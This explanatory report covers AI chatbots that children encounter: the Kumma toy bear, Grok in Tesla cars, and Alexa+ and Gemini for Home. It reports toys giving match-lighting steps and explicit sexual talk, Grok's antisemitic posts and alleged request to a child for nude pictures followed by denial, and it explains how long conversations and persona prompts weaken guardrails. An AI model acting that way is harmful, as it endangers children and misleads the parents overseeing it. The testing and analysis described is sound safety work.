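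iFlytek had used filters for political purposes before the tablet incident. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app* describes how the Android version of the app left out words such as "Tiananmen" and "independence" when it translated speech. That filter protected no child from anything. It did protect the company from the authorities.

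The two incidents also differ in what was wrong with the text. An answer that calls Chinese people stupid and mocks their faces would embarrass a watchmaker in almost any country, and parents had good reason to be angry. The essay on Mao was harshly worded, but many historians would accept its central charge, that Mao was responsible for the persecution of the Cultural Revolution. Scholars estimate that the campaign killed hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly millions. In many other countries, a parent might have objected to the essay's tone, but a company would be unlikely to have punished its staff for it.

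A model trained without foreign views can still depart from the official position. Eric Liu, an analyst at the website China Digital Times, told VOA that a model trained on Maoist websites inside China would condemn Deng Xiaoping, who introduced market reforms. The party wants children to admire both Mao and Deng, so a model has to learn a fairly precise position and not just avoid criticism.

Western companies also make political choices. Google's rules for LaMDA forbade it to take sides on candidates or parties, and some people would object to where Google set that limit. But another company could set a different one, and newspapers could criticise both companies. The Chinese list binds every provider that offers such a service to the public, and among other things it restricts criticism of the government that issues it.

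In the same month as the iFlytek incident, a research institute in Taiwan withdrew an experimental chatbot because it repeated Chinese Communist Party propaganda, according to Radio Free Asia. The institute had trained it on material from China. The Chinese standard would probably have allowed some of the answers that embarrassed the institute.

A regulator elsewhere could still adopt the method without the political list. Testing both what a model refuses and what it answers is useful for any children's product, because a toy that won't discuss the human body can be as bad for a child as one that talks about sex. The regulator would have to publish its questions or let outsiders examine them, so that parents could see which subjects it had decided to keep from their children.

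## The Kumma teddy bear, 2025 to 2026

Toys sold in the United States have to pass outside tests for hazards such as lead, sharp edges and small parts, but in 2025 the country had no comparable test for what a toy says. That November the consumer group PIRG tested what toys say, and a teddy bear called Kumma did worst. Within two weeks its maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, lost its access to OpenAI's models, stopped selling the bear, changed it and put it back on sale. PIRG tested the bear again a month later and after a year.

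### How the bear worked

Kumma costs $99. A small box zipped inside the bear holds the battery, microphone, speaker and a Wi-Fi hotspot used for setup. A child talks to the bear by holding down a button in its paw. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's report on the first test, found that the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The owner could choose a different model on FoloToy's website, including one from the French company Mistral. The hotspot was not secure, and during setup the testers saw a Windows warning that other people might be able to see what they sent.

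FoloToy has disclosed little about the bear's instructions. The owner could enter a short description of the child, but the bear didn't seem to use anything the testers entered there. The owner could also choose the bear's opening line. By default, the bear introduced itself as "your best AI friend".

Kumma also had no age setting, while the testers could set the user's age to five on the other two working toys. FoloToy's website called the bear "the perfect friend for both kids and adults", according to *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. The model apparently had no information about whether a child or an adult was using the bear.

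The website did not promise strong guardrails. FoloToy described some only later, in reply to questions from US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal. One was "constrained interaction design", which the company said limited the range and style of replies in "child-facing modes". In a follow-up letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), the senators asked what this meant in practice and why the safeguards had not prevented the replies that PIRG reported. FoloToy had also told them that it worked with TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. A laboratory can be very good at testing a toy's seams and batteries without ever having tested a chatbot, and the senators asked whether TÜV Rheinland had tested an AI product before.

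### PIRG's test in November 2025

PIRG bought four toys for less than $200 each. Besides Kumma, they were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels with a screen; and Robot MINI, a plastic robot that couldn't stay online long enough for a full test. The testers were adults and did not try the toys with children, but they consulted experts in developmental psychology, who supported their method.

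The testers asked where to find dangerous objects such as knives, pills and matches, raised subjects such as sex, drugs and violence, and told each toy that they had to leave. They asked the sensitive questions both at the start of a conversation and later in longer ones, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Mature topic at the start | Mature topic in a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
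| Grok (Curio) | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Still refused some topics, such as weapons in a game about Norse warriors |
| Miko 3 | Usually told the user to ask a grown-up | Remembered a few exchanges at most, so there was no real long conversation |
| Kumma | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed a wide range of sexual topics in detail |

Kumma's short answers were mixed. When a tester asked what cocaine was, it called it a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, a reasonable answer for many children. When a tester asked where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised asking an adult for help. It also said where to find pills, matches and plastic bags.

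The bear gave those answers when it was running GPT-4o. With Mistral's model, it said that matches were for grown-ups, then cheerfully gave four steps for lighting one. The problem therefore wasn't limited to one provider. PIRG's examples do not show which model was safer, because the match instructions came from one and the sexual conversations from the other. Since the owner could switch models, a good result with one would be little evidence that the bear was safe with another.

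The sexual conversations were the most serious failure. In one, a tester talked about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date, then used a sexual term. Kumma explained it, listed several varieties at the tester's request, and asked which would be most fun to explore. In other conversations, some up to an hour long, the bear gave explicit instructions and brought up sexual role-play scenarios that the testers had not mentioned.

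PIRG acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask these questions in the same way, and the tester in the most explicit conversation was persistent, so the transcripts may not be typical. But a child could easily repeat a word to the bear that they had heard from an older brother or in a video, without knowing what it means. One word could be enough to start an explicit conversation, because Kumma brought up further topics itself.

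It probably did so because of behaviors that make a chatbot useful to adults. GPT-4o answered in numbered lists, added related ideas and ended with a question. Murray and colleagues noted that Kumma used follow-up questions to keep a conversation going. These behaviors can help a child who asks about one dinosaur learn about others, but they make a conversation about an unsuitable subject worse with each reply.

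Curio did not say which model its rocket used, but it may have come from the same provider as the bear's, since Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive children's information. If so, much of the difference between the rocket and the bear must have come from the toymakers' own instructions and filters. Another Curio toy did say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns when a reporter's friend prompted it more aggressively, according to a New York Times article that Murray and colleagues cite.

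The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, and PIRG described the replies it published as a sample. Those replies show that Kumma could produce such conversations, but not how often it did.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. FoloToy at first suspended only Kumma. Its marketing director, Hugo Wu, said an internal audit would cover model safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*.

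On November 14, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise minors. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* that FoloToy then halted sales of all its products.

OpenAI acted within about a day of the report. It had told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations, but there is no sign that it had noticed the bear before PIRG did. A classifier could easily miss this kind of problem, because some of the replies might have been acceptable if an adult had asked for them, and the text that reached OpenAI did not necessarily show that the customer was a toymaker.

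Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy announced on November 24 that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". The halt had lasted about ten days.

A week is very little time to test several models in hour-long conversations, but it is enough to switch models or add a filter, because the bear's language model runs on a server. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and introduced new safety rules through its cloud system. Such changes could also reach bears that children already owned, without anyone having to return them.

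Reports differ on which model the bear used after its return. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have lifted the suspension. Neither company answered his questions, and he couldn't tell which model was the default. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that on November 27 the news agency AFP read on FoloToy's website that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both observations could be correct, because the website offered a choice of models and a platform can connect a product to other companies' models.

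The question came up again in March 2026, when PIRG published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, a report that da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, describes. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests three explanations:

- FoloToy's advertising was false.
- FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, which PIRG's own experience of signing up suggests would have been easy.
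- FoloToy was using one of the OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so in this case the advertising would also have been wrong.

OpenAI did not clarify this, so although a suspension publicly punishes a toymaker, parents cannot be sure that it has changed which model answers their child.

### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

Kumma's worst replies came in long conversations, after milder answers at the start. This is conversational drift, and it probably has several causes.

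One is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. Suppose a bear's instructions are 300 words long and each exchange with the child adds 100 words. The instructions make up half of the text after three exchanges, 9 percent after 30, and about 3 percent after 100. The model chooses its next words based on all the earlier text, so more and more conversation influences that choice alongside the instructions.

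Length can't be the whole explanation, because model providers train their models to give system prompts special weight, and a model can follow one sentence at the top of a very long document. The content of the conversation also matters, because a model tends to match the text so far, including the bear's own replies. Once the bear has answered one borderline question, the model is more likely to answer another that goes slightly further.

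Filters can miss a gradual change too. One that checks each message separately would find nothing wrong with "What other kinds are there?"

The safety training itself can also become less reliable. In an August 2025 statement that Murray and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. This matters even more to a toymaker than its own instructions losing influence, because it relies on the provider's training when those instructions fail. PIRG connected the statement with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after ChatGPT had given him guidance on suicide. His family has sued OpenAI.

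Users also contribute to drift, as the testers did in Facebook's Blender experiments. A child may well repeat whatever got an interesting reaction, even without trying to find the toy's weak points.

PIRG's tests give some idea of how common drift is. In 2025, two toys could hold a long conversation, and one of them, Kumma, became much less safe. In 2026, two of seven toys did, according to Daily Voice. These numbers are too small, and the toys too different, to show whether drift is becoming rarer. Because they are counts of toys, not replies, they also can't be used to estimate how likely a single reply is to go wrong.

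### What a short test misses

Even without drift, a rare failure becomes likely if a toy talks for long enough. If the chance of a bad reply is *p* each time, the chance of at least one bad reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 2 percent over 20 replies and 26 percent over 300.

With drift, the chance of a bad reply rises during the conversation. In an invented example, a second bear's chance starts at 0.005 percent on the first reply and grows by 0.005 percentage points with each further reply, reaching 0.1 percent on the 20th and 1.5 percent on the 300th. The table compares the two bears, assuming one reply every 30 seconds.

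| Length of one conversation | Steady bear: at least one bad reply | Drifting bear: at least one bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 replies (10 minutes) | 2% | 1% |
| 30 replies (15 minutes) | 3% | 2% |
| 120 replies (1 hour) | 11% | 30% |
| 300 replies (2½ hours) | 26% | 90% |

The drifting bear is half as likely as the steady one to give a bad reply in a ten-minute test, but nearly three times as likely to give one within an hour. A reviewer who tried both bears for ten minutes would be slightly more likely to recommend the wrong one.

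Doing more short tests doesn't solve the problem. A tester who holds 15 separate conversations of 20 replies each has only about a 15 percent chance of catching the drifting bear, compared with 90 percent in a single conversation of 300 replies, the same total. The steady bear is equally likely to be caught however the 300 replies are divided.

This supports PIRG's advice to parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, because 15 minutes isn't enough. The drifting bear would still give no bad replies in 70 percent of hour-long tests. A toymaker can use software to hold many long conversations, but few parents will spend several evenings testing a toy.

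The real chances won't follow such a neat pattern. Bad replies tend to come in groups because one makes the next more likely, and a persistent tester will get more of them than a child talking about horses.

Regularly clearing the conversation may be a simple remedy. By the same calculation, if the software started afresh after every 20 replies, the drifting bear's chance of a bad reply over 300 replies would fall from 90 to about 15 percent. Microsoft did something similar when it limited the length of Bing conversations in 2023. Miko 3's short memory had the same effect, but it also made the robot forget what users had just said. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what the colour was, it couldn't answer. Such a forgetful toy isn't much of a companion, although some child-development experts might consider that an advantage.

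### The later tests

In December 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma, which had been back on sale for only a few weeks, no longer taught users how to light matches or told them about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The change was encouraging, but both topics had been in the news, and FoloToy could have blocked them without making the bear much safer in general. Combs (2025) also reported that PIRG still had bigger concerns about the toy industry as a whole.

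The November 2026 result is stronger. Daily Voice reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, where it had done worst a year earlier. PIRG also had little reason to be lenient, since it had first exposed Kumma's problems and was still warning about what other AI toys told children.

So a small company can fix a toy that failed badly without redesigning it. This weakens the argument that a toy with a language model will inevitably talk about sex if the conversation goes on long enough. But publicity does not guarantee a fix. Alilo, which makes a toy bunny, also promised a detailed review after PIRG's 2025 tests, and its bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026.

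It is harder to say what fixed Kumma. FoloToy reported new moderation and safety rules, and it apparently changed the model as well. If most of the improvement came from the new model, another toymaker could get much the same benefit by switching models, but switching might achieve little if the improvement came from the moderation. FoloToy could find out by rerunning the old test conversations with each change switched off in turn, but it has not published any such test. Without those results, other companies can see that a repair is possible but don't know which changes to copy.

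A good result also does not mean that failures are now extremely rare. Daily Voice does not give the number of conversations, their length or the model that the bear was using. If PIRG had heard 300 replies, a bear with a constant failure rate of one in 1,000 replies would have had a 74 percent chance of giving no bad ones. If 1,000 children each heard 300 replies from bears with that failure rate, about 260 of them would get at least one bad reply.

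Ending a conversation stops drift very effectively, because the bear can't continue adding to the unsuitable material. But it can also cut off a child who needs help. A seven-year-old who tells the bear that an adult has touched them may use some of the same words as a tester asking about sex. The bear should then encourage the child to tell a trusted adult, and ending the conversation could teach the child that the subject is forbidden. A toymaker would have to test for this separately, just as the Chinese standard has a separate test for questions that a model should not refuse.

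The result also applies only to the bear as it was in November 2026, because FoloToy can change the model again at any time, possibly to a cheaper one. Pendley gives this as a reason not to buy an AI bear. A less drastic solution would be for toymakers to announce every model change and repeat the long tests before each one, as they would have to for a new battery.

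## Grok in Tesla cars, 2025 to 2026

FoloToy never wanted its bear to discuss sex. Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, sells a chatbot that is meant to be less restrained than others. Musk pitches Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and four days later Tesla, his car company, began delivering cars with Grok available in them. That October, a Canadian journalist reported that it had asked a child in her Tesla for nude pictures. (The toy rocket called Grok that PIRG tested is a different product.)

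### The antisemitic posts

When someone on X tags Grok in a discussion, software gives the model a system prompt and the posts it should answer, and the model writes a public reply. On July 8, 2025, many of these replies were antisemitic. Grok also started calling itself "MechaHitler", as reported in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI blamed its own instructions. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old ones, which changed how Grok interpreted people's posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily switched the bot off. One old instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, The Decoder reported. The prompt also told it not to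 shy away from politically incorrect statements.

Language models already tend to match the tone of a text, and the old instruction strengthened that tendency. Grok would still have answered a polite question politely, so anyone who tested the update with ordinary questions might have noticed nothing wrong. In a hateful thread, Grok added hateful replies, which could then become part of the text it matched next.

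The line about political incorrectness required claims to be "well substantiated". But the model itself had to judge whether they were, in threads where several people might be asserting the same falsehood. Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI removed that line on July 8. It later said that it had deleted the old code and reorganised the whole system, and it promised to publish the new system prompt. According to The Decoder, the revised instructions told Grok not just to repeat what most people think, to rely on its own "knowledge and values", and to treat the media and posts on X as biased. So xAI stopped telling Grok to copy the people it was talking to, but it still wanted a contrarian.

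Musk and xAI gave different accounts of the cause. In its apology, xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). But on July 12 Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to keep Grok away from both political extremes, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reported.

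Both explanations are probably partly right. The outburst stopped within a day without a new model, which suggests that the instructions set it off. But an instruction to copy a tone can only bring out language the model has already learned, and rewriting the prompt doesn't remove that language. The instructions may also have changed more than once. Michigan Public traced the line about political incorrectness to a weekend update, before the one xAI blamed.

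### A conversation about football

Tesla made Grok available in all new cars delivered in the United States from July 12. InsideEVs reported that older cars needed a recent processor, new software and an internet connection. Tesla advertised the feature on X with a personality called "Unhinged", according to Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too*. Canadian drivers got Grok in October.

Farah Nasser, a journalist who has worked for Global News and CBC, was driving her 12-year-old son, her daughter and her daughter's friend, both 10. AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* reports that her son first asked Grok about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer. He then changed the voice to "Gork", which the menu described only as a "lazy male", and they talked about whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer.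 Nasser says Grok then asked for nude pictures.

Nasser told CBC that the adult-content setting and the children's mode were both off. CBC could not verify the conversation, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025). Nasser was driving and did not record it, so her account is the only evidence for the request and the settings.

After parking, she sent the children indoors and filmed herself asking Grok about the earlier conversation. Daily Hive describes the video. When she asked what Grok had wanted her to send, it answered that it was probably a nude, then made a crude sexual remark about itself. When she told it that a ten-year-old had been talking to it, it denied having asked and kept joking.

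This is weaker evidence for the first request than it seems. Nasser's question implied that Grok had made a request, and a language model will often produce a plausible answer to a question like that, whether or not the earlier conversation is still in its history. There is also a small inconsistency, since news reports say the 12-year-old was involved but Nasser spoke of a ten-year-old in the video. But Grok itself introduced nudity into the filmed conversation, and its replies stayed crude after she had mentioned a child, so it could plausibly have made the first request a few minutes earlier.

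Tesla and xAI could have helped settle the matter. xAI was better placed to look for a record, because Tesla says that xAI processes conversations with Grok and that they are anonymous to Tesla. CBC and Daily Hive both asked xAI for comment and received what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Tesla did not answer CBC.

MobileSyrup also pointed out that under xAI's terms, the service is not directed at children under 13, and younger teenagers need a parent's permission. All three children in the car were under 13. The terms are a poor defence for Tesla, though, because it must have expected children to talk to Grok. Its software contained children's stories and trivia games even before the launch, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Update 2025.20 Tear Down Reveals Grok Personalities and Icons*.

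### How a personality works

A chatbot can use the same language model for all its personalities. When a user picks one from the menu, the software can put a different system prompt in front of the conversation and, in some cases, switch to a different synthetic voice. The model then continues the text as that character would.

Tech Dev Notes, an independent website, has published what appear to be the prompts for Grok's voices. xAI has not confirmed them, and the car may use other versions. The prompt for Sal, the "smooth male", covers little besides his deep voice, his name and the language he should speak. The prompt for Gork describes him as "a lazy, sarcastic, and super funny bastard". If the car used similar text, Nasser's son changed Grok's personality when he picked from what looked like a list of voices. Nasser told CBC that a label such as "R-rated" would have stopped her son from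 pressing the button.

Such a prompt can override caution learned in fine-tuning for several reasons. Fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model learned from the many crude comedians in its pretraining text. It also teaches the model to follow its system prompt, which conflicts with the learned caution when the prompt asks for a rude character. And if most examples of careful behaviour show a polite assistant, the model may treat caution as part of that character and drop both when it plays Gork, for whom a refusal would be out of character. It is unclear how much each of these contributed in Grok's case.

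The model doesn't have to adopt the rude character completely for this to matter. Suppose that a polite assistant would answer a remark about football with a sexual joke once in a million replies, and a crude comedian once in 500. If the prompt makes the model behave like the comedian in only a tenth of its replies, the overall chance is

0.1 × 1/500 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/5,000.

In this invented example, the joke is about 200 times as likely as with the polite assistant, but a tester who listened to 1,000 replies would have only about an 18 percent chance of hearing it.

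Grok's many personalities make it harder to test. The list found in Tesla's software before the launch had 14, and the car later offered five voices. If every voice works with every personality, there are 70 combinations, and a good result with one is little evidence about the others. FoloToy's bear had the same problem because it offered a choice of models.

A filter outside the model can enforce firm limits better, because it doesn't play a character. Gork could still insult people's taste in footballers while a classifier blocked every request for nude pictures, whichever personality was in use. The only exception xAI might want is for personalities that it sells as sexual.

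### The controls in the car

Shop4Tesla, a seller of Tesla accessories, described two switches in the first version of the car's Grok app. One allowed swearing and adult topics, and the other, Kids Mode, was for child-friendly replies. Nasser says hers were both off, a middle setting that a parent might reasonably have thought suitable for a family. Her account suggests that the adult switch did not control how Gork behaved.

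When Grok reached British Teslas in early 2026, Auto Express listed two children's modes and five rated 18+: Unhinged, Motivation, Argumentative, Romantic and Sexy. The age rating is a better warning than the label "lazy male", and it is especially useful for Motivation, because that name alone would not put off a child.

In April 2026, Tesla's support page, *Grok*, mentioned personalities "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged" but neither of the two switches. A driver could use Grok as a guest, without an account. This is good for privacy, but xAI may then have no date of birth even for the owner, let alone for a passenger.

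Parents can lock Tesla's parental controls with a PIN. A software update of May 30, 2026, let owners use these controls to block the web browser, video player and games, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026). Grok is not on the full list of controls in Tesla's *Safety & Security Settings*, from a Model S manual on the company's Chinese website, although other countries' editions may differ. The later updates in Tessie's *2026.44.3.2 release notes & statistics*, which run to December 2, 2026, don't add a control for Grok either. Parents therefore apparently can't use the PIN to stop a child from opening Grok, which has a "Sexy" mode.

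Kids Mode may protect children less than its name suggests. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, tested Grok in January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and concluded that it did not effectively identify teenage users. The testers used the phone app, the website and X, so the result doesn't show how well Kids Mode works in a Tesla, where the software has even less information about who is speaking.

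Over the same period, Grok became easier to use and gained more functions. It could set destinations in British cars, and an update in spring 2026 let drivers start it by saying "Hey Grok" if they had switched the option on. By July it could make phone calls (Agarwal, *Tesla’s Summer Update adds smarter Grok, personalized navigation, and Caraoke scoring*, 2026).

Some of Grok's replies in 2026 were inoffensive but unsuitable for a driver. In Carwow's *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used*, a reviewer tried the personalities on the road. The meditation mode invited him to close his eyes, and the motivation mode told him to do 20 press-ups. Few drivers would obey, but these replies suggest that the personalities came from a phone app and nobody had adapted them properly to a moving car. The Unhinged mode could be more dangerous. The Decoder reported that, in a demonstration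 of another version of Grok, this mode responded to repeated interruptions with a 30-second scream.

The legal pressure on Grok in 2026 was mainly over the images it generated. In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to create sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A ruling against the companies might make xAI more cautious in general, but an image filter would not change what Gork says in a car.

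### Adult choice in a shared space

There is a good case for letting adults choose an unrestrained assistant. Swearing and sexual talk are legal for adults, who can already get both from films, podcasts and comedians, and it isn't obvious why a software company should stop a woman driving alone from hearing a rude joke. Stricter filters also block many harmless replies for each bad one they catch, so a driver who wants to talk about a crime novel or a medical problem may find a careful chatbot useless. Many people clearly want a less careful one. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that adult uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. However, that figure is weak evidence of what people want in their cars.

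Everyone in a car hears the personality that one person chooses, whereas someone who picks the Sexy mode on a phone with headphones affects nobody else. Children in the back can't leave, and the parent who would normally step in is watching the road. The same problem arises in living rooms, where some smart speakers now also offer a choice of personality. A setting can also stay on after the person who chose it has finished using it, so a father who tried Unhinged on the way home might leave it on for the school run.

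Grok composes each reply on the spot, so a parent can't check in advance what it will say to a child or ask the child to do. A car radio can also play an obscene song to the same children, but the song is the same every time, so a parent can learn to skip it and a warning label on the album is accurate.

Tesla has also put Grok into its robotaxis (Wilson, *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi*, 2026). Strangers use these cars one after another, so if one passenger's choice of personality for Grok carried over, the next passenger would hear one they had not chosen.

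These problems justify making the adult modes hard to start by accident, but not banning rude assistants for adults. Tesla could require the PIN that already protects the browser, and have the car return to the ordinary assistant at the start of every drive. With both changes, an adult who wants Unhinged would need a few more seconds to start it.

But a PIN on the 18+ modes would not have helped Nasser, because her son found Gork among the ordinary voices. She says she had also left adult content off, which is the kind of choice adults are supposed to make under this argument. For the setting to work, it has to limit what every voice can say, and Tesla or xAI has to test each voice with adult content off before offering it to a family.

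## Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, 2025 to 2026

Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, and Google began to offer Gemini for Home that October. Both put language models into smart speakers, replacing software that families already relied on for timers, music and lights. A smart speaker is of little use without its assistant, whereas a driver can ignore Grok and still use the car. Most of the documented failures since then have been false statements or malfunctions, and the most disturbing was an exchange with a four-year-old girl.

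### Why Alexa+ was late

Amazon first announced an AI version of Alexa in September 2023 and planned to have a test version ready in early 2024. Fortune (2024) obtained internal documents that mention at least three later target dates for a public announcement, the last of them November 14, 2024, and Amazon missed them all. *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025) reported that some early testers thought the new Alexa was worse than ChatGPT and others said it tended to drone on.

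Much of the difficulty came from the old software. The original Alexa looked for answers in a fixed set of facts and fetched replies people had written in advance. Former employees said combining this software with language models was unexpectedly hard, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative AI* (2025). In some internal tests, Alexa devices stopped working.

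Accuracy was another obstacle. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, said in January 2025 that hallucinations "have to be close to zero". He said the services connected to Alexa received billions of requests a week, so even a very rare error would happen often. An employee told the reporters that Amazon still had to add child safety filters.

Amazon presented Alexa+ in New York on February 26, 2025. It had delayed the public release to March 31 at the earliest because Alexa+ answered test questions incorrectly, according to a Washington Post report summarised in PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*. The first version also lacked several promised features. eWeek reported in April that these included writing stories for children, and that Amazon said they did not yet meet its standards for public release.

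These reports attribute the delay mainly to problems with accuracy, speed and reliability, and barely mention offensive replies. Google had kept LaMDA out of its speakers largely because it feared such replies. By 2025 models had become much less likely to insult a polite user, so it makes sense that Amazon worried more about a wrong answer or a lamp that wouldn't switch on.

### How Alexa+ handles a request

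Alexa+ uses many models. Amazon says these include its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, and that its software matches each request with the model best suited to the task. In 2023 the company planned to use a single custom-built model, according to Fortune (2025). Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, called the new design "model agnostic" in TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*. He did not say which model handles which requests, so a parent who hears a bad answer can't tell which company's model produced it.

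A voice assistant can tell a different joke each time, but it should respond to "turn off the lamp" the same way every time. In the talk *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Amazon engineers described two of their main problems as balancing predictability with creativity and getting the software to choose the right API, the command one program sends to another. When someone asks for the lamp to go off, a model can interpret the request and choose a command, which conventional software then carries out. Amazon has not published how many requests still follow the older fixed rules from start to finish.

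Alexa+ sometimes fails to carry out a request that it has apparently understood. *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) describes a user who asked it to turn off a light in ten minutes. The assistant kept creating a routine and confirming it, but the light stayed on. Only one user reported this problem.

The Irish Times reported that some of Amazon's models check for inappropriate replies and hallucinations. More checks can slow the answer, and Amazon acknowledges a tension between accuracy and speed. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* advertises Claude's resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. This resistance helps against deliberate attacks like those on Tay, but it does less to protect small children, because they aren't trying to trick the model.

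Amazon offers a separate version for children, Alexa+ Kids, which a parent turns on by creating a child profile. Amazon told the television station WXIX that it adds filters designed for children and may refer a child who raises a sensitive topic to a trusted adult, according to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026). Alexa+ Kids also blocks voice purchases and, on two music services, songs with explicit lyrics.

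According to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, Alexa+ worked on most Echo speakers by November 2025, though some older ones kept the original Alexa. It has since spread to other companies' speakers, televisions and cars. In October 2026 Amazon added tablets with Alexa+ built in (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). It also added new Echo devices, including a children's model. Amazon (2026) said hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa.

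### How Google introduced Gemini for Home

Google planned to bring Gemini to every speaker, smart display, camera and doorbell it had made in the previous decade, according to Google's *Gemini for Home*. Owners had to join an early access program to get it. Google extended the voice assistant to all of Canada in March 2026 and to 16 more countries in April (Google, 2026). By late May, most existing users in 19 countries could opt in, and Germany followed in June. The assistant was still in early access in late November.

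Google upgraded the assistant to its Gemini 3.1 model in May. In its release notes, Google describes separate work to speed up device commands and to use newer models for factual answers, which suggests that the software processes the two kinds of request in partly different ways. Google does not explain there how the software separates them. The notes include a warning that Gemini helped write them and that they may need corrections.

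The owner can choose how much the assistant filters its replies. Google uses Voice Match, which recognises the voices of enrolled household members, to decide who gets filtered replies. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* lists three settings, with the following effects.

| Setting | Recognised child | Recognised adult | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all responses | Filtered | Unfiltered | Unfiltered |
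| Filter responses for guests | Filtered | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| Filter responses for everyone | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |

The first setting is risky in any home that children visit, because a child whose voice the speaker doesn't recognise gets the same replies as an adult. Under the second setting, an unrecognised adult gets a duller answer, which is a much smaller problem. Google warns that the filters "aren't perfect" and tells parents to supervise their children.

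Recognising adults also lets Google relax the rules for them. In May 2026 it changed its safeguards so that adults could get more answers, and gave a margarita recipe as an example. Refusing to give an adult such a recipe is the kind of overcaution that China's second refusal test is meant to catch.

At the end of May, Google did not yet allow homes with a child's account under Family Link, its parental control service, to join early access to Gemini. Oddly, this precaution did not apply to families whose children had no accounts. They could get Gemini at once, and the speaker would treat the children as guests.

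### An inappropriate remark to a four-year-old

Around late February 2026, a four-year-old girl in Texas asked Alexa+ for a silly story, as she often did, and then began telling it a story of her own about a princess. Alexa interrupted and said it would love to see what she was wearing. When she said she had a skirt on, it asked to look at the skirt. Her mother, Christine Hosterman, challenged the device, which apologised and said it couldn't see anything, but she got rid of it.

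Amazon said Alexa had misunderstood a request and tried to start Show and Tell, a feature that describes whatever is in front of the device's camera. A safeguard for child profiles had kept the camera off. Amazon's explanation is plausible because both remarks were about looking at something. A software expert interviewed by the station said he had a feeling that a stranger had taken over the conversation. Amazon said that its employees could not join a conversation.

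Hosterman also said the transcript had changed by the time she turned the device back on. According to Amazon, its staff can't edit transcripts, but the text on the screen may update automatically until the conversation is final.

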